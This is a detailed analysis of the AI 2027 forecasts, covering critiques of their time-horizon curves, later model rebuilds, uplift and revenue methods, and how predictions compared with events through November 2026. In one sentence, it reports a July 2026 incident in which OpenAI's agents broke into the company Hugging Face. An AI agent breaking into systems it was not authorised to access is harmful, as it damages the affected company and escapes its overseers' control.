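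titotal's main target was the superexponential curve, whose doublings, each 10% shorter than the last, lead to an infinite time horizon after 45 months. The horizon after *t* months is

15 minutes ÷ (1 − *t*/45)^6.58

where 6.58 is the number of 10% reductions it takes to halve something. After 30 months, an AI on this curve can do tasks that take a person about two months of working time. After 40 months the figure is about 240 years, and after 44 months it is over nine million years. Beyond 45 months the formula gives complex numbers, which mean nothing as task lengths.

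A curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it gives nonsense later, as titotal accepted. The simulation also stops using the curve once the horizon is long enough. But titotal thought such an odd curve needed strong evidence, and the supplement had little. Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally have allowed for others, but he still found it more plausible than titotal's alternative.

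On this curve, the forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today. A Reddit user changed the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for an SC was still in 2026, with a median of 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would delay Jurkovic's SC date by more than 13 years if each took a constant 4.5 months, but delay it by less than 16 months on the superexponential curve.

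Shortly before the critique appeared, Lifland had put a revised model online. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, and a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. The revised model varies the 10% figure between runs and often delays the switch to faster-than-exponential growth until horizons are longer. titotal saw no reason for this delay. Lifland replied that the case for each doubling being easier than the last is stronger for long tasks, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

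Past data couldn't show which curve was right, because METR's series then had only 11 models in it. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, and both matched about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that somebody could defend, without endorsing any of them:

| How time horizons grow | Jurkovic's SC | Lifland's SC |
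|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with help from AI research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster 2024–2025 rate continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected even the automated coder (AC), a less demanding milestone, to arrive in the future, so the first row is already wrong. The other rows differ by anywhere from a few years to an infinite time.

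The supplement's arguments for superexponential growth were also inconclusive. One was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, which if anything is evidence against superexponential growth, and Lifland removed the argument. Another was that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this for language models, because they have far more examples of short tasks than long ones to learn from, but Lifland and Kokotajlo kept the general idea.

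Horizons grew faster than exponentially in every run, even those the supplement called exponential, because progress sped up as AI began to help with research. Lifland accepted that the supplement should have made this clear.

titotal also ran the equation for this speedup backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Lifland said that he and Kokotajlo had not had time to look into this part of the critique, and that the speedup seemed reasonable intuitively. Of all titotal's points, this one mattered most for the date. Without the speedup, Lifland's median from the benchmarks-and-gaps method was four years later, and six months after the critique the forecasters found that their model had exaggerated it.

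The description of the benchmarks-and-gaps method also did not match its code. In the text, a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for saturating the benchmark. The simulation instead used each forecaster's own range, which was August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. titotal called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding that a table in the supplement listed those ranges. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but agreed that the text should have explained the adjustment.

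Lifland and Jurkovic reported that changing the curve's assumed ceiling of 2 made little difference, but they had only tried ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, all above the saturation score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the best fit had AI already close to its maximum. Lifland reasonably rejected that fit, because it put the maximum at 0.5 when the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0. But he agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. It was partly left over from a version the team had built before METR published its time-horizon research.

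The most public mistake was a graph on AI 2027's website with a curve that didn't come from the forecasting model. The curve showed time horizons rising to a superhuman coder in early 2027, and Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph and compared newly released models with it. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the forecasting model used 10%. The graph also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. It left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and this made the fit look better. The team said it had dropped them because their horizons were too short to be meaningful.

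Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. He then plotted real simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that the curve didn't represent them, and apologized. So a new AI system that landed on the curve was not evidence that the forecasting model worked, though readers could easily have thought it was.

titotal's broadest complaint was that too many of the model's numbers had no data behind them. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that nobody could yet include every important factor and also test each one, and that theirs was still the best timelines model available. They maintained that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility. But Lifland conceded that so many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably tuned them towards his existing beliefs to some extent. He first wrote that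 the critique would not move their medians much, and later added that it might.

Even the best available model can be weak evidence. The team had already chosen 2027 when it used the model to check that date, and titotal's six curves show how easily a date can pass that kind of check.

### The December 2025 rebuild

On 30 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines and takeoff models with a single three-stage simulation, the AI Futures Model.

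The first stage ends when the AC arrives. Like the old model, it starts from METR's time horizons and a guess at the horizon an AC would need, but it ties horizons to effective compute instead of the date. Effective compute and horizons both grow more slowly if companies can't keep buying chips at the current rate, and faster if AI speeds up research.

The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI has automated coding by then but still lacks research taste. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. That speedup may be modest, because experiments still need computing power.

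In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Better research taste makes research more productive, which leads to AI with even better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. Each doubling of AI's research uplift takes less time than the one before if taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, and more time if it doesn't.

In the old takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, the median ratio is 1.2 if only taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. The new model's takeoffs are faster than that because it also includes the computing power a real company would keep adding. Taste alone makes doublings get shorter in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the old model.

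The AI Futures Project also compared the old time-horizon model with the new one, setting every parameter to Lifland's median. The SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| What changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
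| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The January 2027 date is from the old model's superexponential case. Its exponential case gave September 2028, and measured from that date, the change is 3.25 years instead of five.

Two corrections produced the largest delay. The old model assumed, without the forecasters noticing, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a one-off doubling in research effort speeds up progress only for a while. The old model also overestimated the speedup from AI that was still well short of an SC. About half of that excess came from a bug, and the rest came from an optimistic choice about how the speedup would build up.

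Most of the five-year delay came from the forecasters changing how they modelled progress. Only about 0.6 years came from AI's 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Lifland's personal forecast of 2030 was later than the first model's output because he had suspected that the model contained mistakes.

The third stage remains the least tested. The AI Futures Project calculates general abilities, as opposed to AI research abilities, "very roughly", and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats the step from a SAR to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as just another milestone in AI research. Sceptics usually expect something else to hold AI back at that point, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and evidence that AI research is speeding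 up doesn't show that they're wrong.

### A model with eight parameters

The new model has 33 parameters. One of them, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move its predicted date for the AC from 2028 to 2049, according to Thomas Kwa in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). This parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, so it replaces the 10% figure that titotal had criticized. Kwa suspects that nobody can estimate it well, because time horizon is too poorly defined.

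He therefore built a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. It predicts *f*, the share of AI research work that AI can do. Software efficiency *S* improves according to

*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

Here *S*′ is the rate at which *S* increases, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is computing power. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half of all the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into each of the rest, and if AI can do 99%, a hundred times as much. The exponents *α* and *ζ* control how much extra labour and computing power help. The last exponent, *β*, controls how quickly software gets harder to improve.

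Effective compute is *C* × *S*, and *f* rises with its logarithm along an S-shaped curve. At the optimistic end of Kwa's range for the curve's steepness, going from 50% to 99% automation takes roughly 1,000 times as much effective compute, and at the pessimistic end it takes about 240 million times as much. Kwa's starting growth rates, 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, multiply effective compute by 13 each year. If that rate held, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

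In the full model, automation speeds up software progress, and the growth of computing power eventually slows. Kwa's summary gives the median date for 99% automation as the second half of 2032, although he also gives it as mid-2032. He made several assumptions that favour later dates, including that AI never automates all the work and that superhuman research taste provides no separate boost. He concludes that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 in any reasonable model, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down.

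The simpler model shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential time horizons. It is less useful as an independent check on the AI Futures Model, because Kwa took his parameter values from educated guesses in other timelines models and from asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the project. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

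### Why long time horizons are hard to measure

Better measurements of time horizons might have settled whether doublings are getting easier, but METR's method works best when a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. When a model passes nearly all the tasks in the suite, the 50% point on the fitted curve falls beyond the longest task, and METR has to extrapolate.

Suppose the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours, and a model completes eight of them. With a plausible slope for the curve, the model's 50% horizon would be about 79 hours. If it had completed seven, the horizon would be about 43 hours. With eight successes but a curve a third less steep, it would be about 177 hours. One lucky run or a small change in the fit can therefore shift the estimate more than several months of real progress would.

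Longer tasks would help, but someone has to do them first to find out how long they take. Each doubling in length roughly doubles the working time METR must pay for. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were growing steadily or accelerating towards infinity.

METR extended its suite in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. This gives strong models tasks they can fail. But if a task's length is an estimate, any error in it carries over to the horizon. With more open-ended tasks, a change in the trend could also come from the new mix of tasks rather than from the models.

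Even if the forecasters could measure time horizons perfectly, they wouldn't know what horizon an automated coder needs. In April 2025, Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder differed by a factor of 80. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

### Uplift and revenue

For these reasons, the August 2026 update added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. The forecasters' favourite extends the trend in coding uplift. If the present uplift is *U*, the uplift when the AC arrives is *A*, and the excess over 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait is

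*D* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. Together they give a wait of 21 months. If the present uplift is 1.2 instead, the excess has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes about 33 months.

His evidence allows an even wider range. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4. The table shows the wait for the AC in months from August 2026, assuming that it arrives at an uplift of 20.

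| Uplift in August 2026 | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

The AC could arrive in May 2027 or in late 2031, depending on which row and column are right.

The doubling time is just as uncertain as the starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

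The two surveys aren't directly comparable, though. The first figure is a median among some of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. The doubling time is also very sensitive to the first figure, because that figure's excess over 1 is small. If the true starting uplift had been 1.5, the excess would have doubled every 2.7 months instead of every two. Employees also probably overestimate their uplift. The forecasters argue that this affects the doubling time only if the bias has been growing. That is true if people exaggerate the excess by a constant factor, but not necessarily if they exaggerate in some other way.

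It is also unclear why an uplift of 20 should mean that an AC has arrived. One reader of the update pointed out that AI could make programmers much faster and still achieve nothing without them. If AI does 95% of the work almost instantly and people do the remaining 5%, the uplift is 20, but a company that fired its programmers would finish nothing. The full AI Futures Model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Under that assumption, its median uplift at the AC is 32, which the forecasters lowered to 20 for the simple version. The assumption may well be true, but the uplift trend is not evidence for it.

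In the other new method, the forecasters relate the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold with every 15-point rise in the score. They extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an AC.

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Nobody knows how much a company with an AC would earn. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected this to slow and used a median current rate of five- to sevenfold. At those rates, raising the revenue threshold tenfold would delay the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

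### Do the three methods agree independently?

Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the AC. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently"; he said he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would give. The agreement made him slightly more confident in his forecast.

This gives some protection against choosing numbers to fit an answer, but the three methods aren't independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. Someone who expects an AC soon will tend to think that current uplift is high and growing quickly, and that an AC needs only a moderate horizon or revenue. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that subconscious bias may have affected the inputs, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

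The three methods also share most of their modeling. Each one estimates how capable AI must be to count as an AC, and the same simulation then calculates when a company will reach that level. If the simulation is wrong about how fast computing power grows or how much AI helps research, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The December 2025 rebuild had shown that such errors can shift the date by several years.

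Suppose each method's date has a typical error of two years. Averaging the three dates would reduce the typical error to about 1.2 years if the errors were independent, but only to about 1.9 years if they had a correlation of 0.8. With errors that correlated, using three methods would be hardly better than using one.

A better test would be for different people to choose the inputs without seeing each other's answers. The August update somewhat resembles this, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each set their own parameters and weights. Their final medians for the AC were up to 26 months apart. So the agreement between methods mostly shows that Kokotajlo's guesses are consistent with one another, which doesn't make them accurate.

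A harsher test came less than three months later, when Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's report on Anthropic. They kept only the simulation runs that matched this figure, and the median SAR date in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026. Both results come from a small, unusual minority of runs, so they depend on the model being right in circumstances to which it assigned very little probability.

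The evidence behind the 1.7 is also thin. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Lifland and his co-authors have examined their model's parameters and structure to find out why it missed the acceleration, but say they could not reach any strong conclusions.

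## How has AI 2027 compared with events so far?

People take AI 2027 seriously partly because of an older forecast by one of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published the blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026. The co-author who introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten wrote of the earlier post, "He got it all right", and then listed some exceptions.

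### The 2021 forecast

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the post with Kokotajlo year by year. These are some of its main predictions:

| Prediction | Predicted for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies earn back the cost of training a model within a year or so | 2023 | OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
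| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | 2024 | About 3 × 10²⁵, for the model Grok-2 |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda spreads until liberals and conservatives use separate technology | 2024–2026 | Mostly didn't happen |
| Companies improve AI by letting it work for longer, instead of making it bigger | 2025 | Happened |
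| An AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy well | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| AI assistants finally become useful | 2026 | Happened, in both Collier's and Kokotajlo's view |

Kokotajlo's most accurate predictions were about what AI companies would build. He told Collier that he kept asking what the obvious next step was. Once a model can predict text, a company can train it to chat, then to write notes to itself while working on a problem, then to work alongside other models that check its answers. He said he was lucky to get the exact years right.

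Kokotajlo did worse at predicting how the rest of the world would respond. He overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories, and he thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, although he finds its real extent hard to judge. Collier suggested that people with short timelines tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, because he had also underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. He had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and says there are already billions.

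In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum user called Jonny graded 35 predictions from the post, covering 2022 to 2024, and judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Jonny also thought the technical predictions were generally more accurate than the ones about society.

Grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and another grader could easily have reached a different total. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. Jonny listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier called it a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

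It is also hard to tell how surprising the correct predictions were. Some were easy, such as "the hype is building" in 2022. Jonny rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and all the wrong predictions scored at least 3, so the easy ones helped the overall record. Jonny also chose these ratings in 2025, when it was hard to forget how things had turned out. Kokotajlo remembers that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic read the post in 2021 and thought it seemed about right. So the post is good evidence that he was following the right trends when few people outside the field were, but weaker evidence that he could see further than other insiders. By 2025 many more people were following the same trends.

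Kokotajlo thinks his record deserves some weight, but not too much. His 2021 post covered the changes from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. AI 2027 covers fewer years but more changes, including AI taking over AI research.

### The pace multiplier

The AI 2027 team explained how it grades the newer scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction with a number in it, the team estimates a pace multiplier:

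pace = time the story took to reach a level ÷ time reality took to reach it

A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the story, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than the leading company's does in AI 2027. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025 and reached $500 billion around October, about six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after two to three months. The real pace was therefore between a third and a half of the scenario's, depending on the day in June. The AI 2027 team put it at 44%.

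The multiplier can make a short delay look much more serious, especially early on. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from the end of September, found that everything predicted for August in the story had essentially happened, about a month late. If events that took five months in the story took six in reality, the pace was 0.83, and at that pace an event two years into the story would happen almost five months late.

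### Results for 2025

In February 2026 the team estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. These were its main findings:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
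| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Uplift in AI software research | Already noticeable in April 2025 | Well behind |

AI 2027 clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench. The record was already 72% when the team made its prediction, and it rose by only 2.5 of the expected 13 points over the forecast period. Even at the end of the year, it was only 81%. The AI Futures Project notes that participants in a separate forecasting survey made a similar mistake, predicting 88% for the end of the year. Those participants also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

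Whether time horizons have kept pace with AI 2027 depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR's measurements of the 80% horizon were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the misdrawn graph on the scenario's website. The simulation run is the better test of the model, but the public saw the graph, and a reader who checked the forecast against it would reasonably say that AI had fallen behind.

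The AI 2027 team thought that most of the story's predictions without numbers were on pace, though some were easy or vague. For example, the story describes companies writing rules for their models' behaviour, which they were already doing when it came out. The team also gave itself credit for predicting that companies would update models "frequently". One reader took this to mean daily or weekly retraining, and thought the prediction deserved a B at best. The story was more clearly wrong about competition. It gives the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the team thought the real lead was no more than two.

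### How the choice of average changes the date

The team based its estimate of 65% on 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, where events had mostly kept pace with the story. The 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the team grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. It argued that computing power should count for less because the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of it. That reason is sensible, and the grouping made the team's own forecast look worse.

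The choice makes a large difference once somebody uses the pace to predict a date. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
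| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 predictions can therefore put the start of takeoff almost a year earlier or later. The team thought even the 65% row was too early, because companies won't be able to keep increasing their computing power and staff so quickly. After allowing for this, they put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecasters expected events to move more slowly than the story, so a pace below 1 doesn't mean they were too optimistic. The superhuman coder arrives 23 months into AI 2027. In April 2025, Nikola Jurkovic's median forecast for its arrival was 2028, which corresponds to a pace of roughly 0.6, and Eli Lifland's was 2030, or a pace of less than 0.4. Compared with those paces, AI was slightly ahead of Jurkovic's forecast and far ahead of Lifland's.

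But this comparison, like the table, assumes the story is right about how capable AI has to be to automate coding. If AI has to be much more capable than that, events could match all the early predictions and the superhuman coder could still arrive years late. The pace multiplier only moves a date that Kokotajlo originally chose by judgement.

### The dispute about uplift

The newsletter Second Thoughts published an outside assessment a few months later. Its writer argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, which the team estimated at only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The writer also argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in the real world.

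Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the writer had misunderstood the 17%, which was a pace. It was so low mainly because they now thought AI had been helping researchers less in April 2025 than they had believed at the time. By their revised estimate, AI was helping researchers at the end of the year only about as much as AI 2027 had assumed at the start of its scenario.

For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that uplift is 1.2 today and will rise by 0.02 a month. Uplift is actually 1.0 today, but it does rise by 0.02 a month. After ten months it reaches 1.2, where the forecast started, so the pace multiplier is zero even though the forecaster was exactly right about the rate of growth.

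Kokotajlo was right that a pace of 17% didn't mean progress was 17% as fast as expected, and the writer corrected the post. But the mistake about the starting point still matters, because the later part of AI 2027 depends on how much AI helps with research, and AI was helping less than the team had thought.

The evidence about how much AI speeds up work was also poor. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median respondent said AI doubled their coding speed. Lifland called the team's own figure for the speedup an educated guess.

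Kokotajlo also objected that one of the measures, revenue, is a good indicator of real use, and that AI companies' revenue had since risen further above the AI 2027 prediction. Second Thoughts agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but considered it low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggested.

By then Lifland thought valuations had caught up too. In AI 2027, the leading company is worth about $1 trillion in April 2026. A reader pointed out that OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, but Lifland put more trust in private share trading and in reports that Anthropic was raising money at a $900 billion valuation. Official valuations stay the same for months and then jump when a company raises money, so the pace measured from them can change a lot in a few weeks without any change in AI.

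### The revisions of July and August 2026

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress to about 75% of the pace in AI 2027. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method. Kokotajlo calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace. As a result, he moved his own forecast one month earlier.

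Some of the increase may have come from changes to the list of predictions. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. It also split research uplift into two measures, one for publicly available AI and one for AI inside the companies. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now. But with a different list, the change from 65% to 75% or more doesn't reliably measure how much AI has sped up, and the newer figure doesn't cover the scenario's whole record.

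The team thought the story's section on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The section on mid-2026 had done worse:

- **China:** in the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes buying computing power a priority. The team hadn't heard of anything like this happening.
- **Security:** the story's leading company can protect itself against professional criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The team doubted that this was true of OpenAI or Anthropic, which weren't yet secure against current AI agents.
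- **Public attention:** the team had chosen a survey question to measure how much the public cared about AI, and the answers hadn't moved. The team called this its biggest error.

The team thought AI 2027 was about right on how far behind China's AI would be. Chinese models were roughly four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about six in the story, and the team suspected that the index understated the gap.

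Readers argued about the survey result. The team felt that people were paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier, and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey question. One reader thought the team had this impression because it spent time with people who already cared about AI. The reader also thought most of the public had ignored even the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The team agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over the team's impressions.

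Someone else pointed out that public attention doesn't change how fast AI improves. The team agreed and said it should perhaps have left public attention out of the calculation, which would have given earlier dates. Leaving it out would be reasonable, but it would also mean removing the worst result after seeing it. Outsiders would find the grade easier to trust if the team had published a fixed list of predictions and weights in April 2025.

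AI 2027's errors resemble those in Kokotajlo's 2021 post, where he also predicted governments and public opinion less accurately than what AI companies would build. This weakness matters more for AI 2027 because its endings depend on what officials in Washington and Beijing decide.

### Do the early years say anything about 2027?

One reader of Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 is two stories. In the first, AI keeps improving much as it had before. In the second, which starts in early 2027, it suddenly begins to take over most office work. The reader didn't think that the first story coming true would be evidence for the second, because jobs include a lot of awkward work that AI showed no sign of being able to do.

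Second Thoughts made a milder version of this argument. It said that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect something slower and more complicated don't disagree much about the years before AI reaches human level, so those years can't do much to settle the question. Lifland replied that there would be useful evidence before then, but that people would have to look for it and interpret it carefully.

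A correct prediction about OpenAI's revenue in 2025 is very weak evidence that AI will automate research in 2027, since someone who didn't expect that automation could have made the same prediction. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are better evidence, because the 2027 forecast depends on that speedup. The AI Futures Project expected that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

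### The November 2026 comparison

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic provided a measurement of this kind. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this wasn't due to faster growth in Anthropic's training compute.

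Lifland and colleagues based their 1.7-fold speedup on METR's rounder estimate of a doubling and its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. November 2026 was 19 months after AI 2027 was published, and the scenario reaches that speedup about five months later, at 24 months. Progress was therefore running at 24/19, or about 1.26, times the scenario's pace. In February, the pace for research uplift had been 0.17.

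AI's effect on research almost certainly didn't change that much in nine months. In February the team relied on surveys and its own judgement to estimate how much AI sped up software work. In November it used benchmark scores to measure overall progress, and its data included some unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that METR's result puts events several months ahead of the story. But he thinks someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there had been one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and no lasting acceleration.

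The five-month lead also depends on using the middle of METR's wide range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it alone would make progress about 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast. In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as the forecasters assumed in 2025, overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. Real progress would therefore be ahead of the story if the figure were 1.7, but behind it if the figure were 1.2.

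Naam reached the opposite conclusion in the same month, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 predicted, and that the gap was widening.

Naam's and METR's results could both be right, because AI could be improving quickly on tidy benchmark problems but slowly on messier work. AI 2027 forecast time horizons for METR's kind of task, so that forecast could be accurate even if AI does much worse inside OpenAI. But AI will have to do the messier work to take over research, and Naam's data come closer to measuring that. They cover only a few months, though, and leave out Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

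## Why have the authors' dates moved later and then earlier?

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later through most of 2025 and earlier at each update in 2026. The later dates came largely from corrections to their models, and the earlier ones mainly from evidence that AI was improving faster than they had expected. METR's report on Anthropic prompted the biggest revision of 2026, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

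The table shows the two forecasters' medians. Lifland collected the AGI forecasts up to January 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human-level AI | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | Human-level AI | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | Point of no return | 2030 | |
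| 2021 | AGI (Kokotajlo), transformative AI (Lifland) | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | AGI | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| February to April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (AC) | late 2029 | 2032 |
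| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC, at the fastest feasible pace | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2027 |

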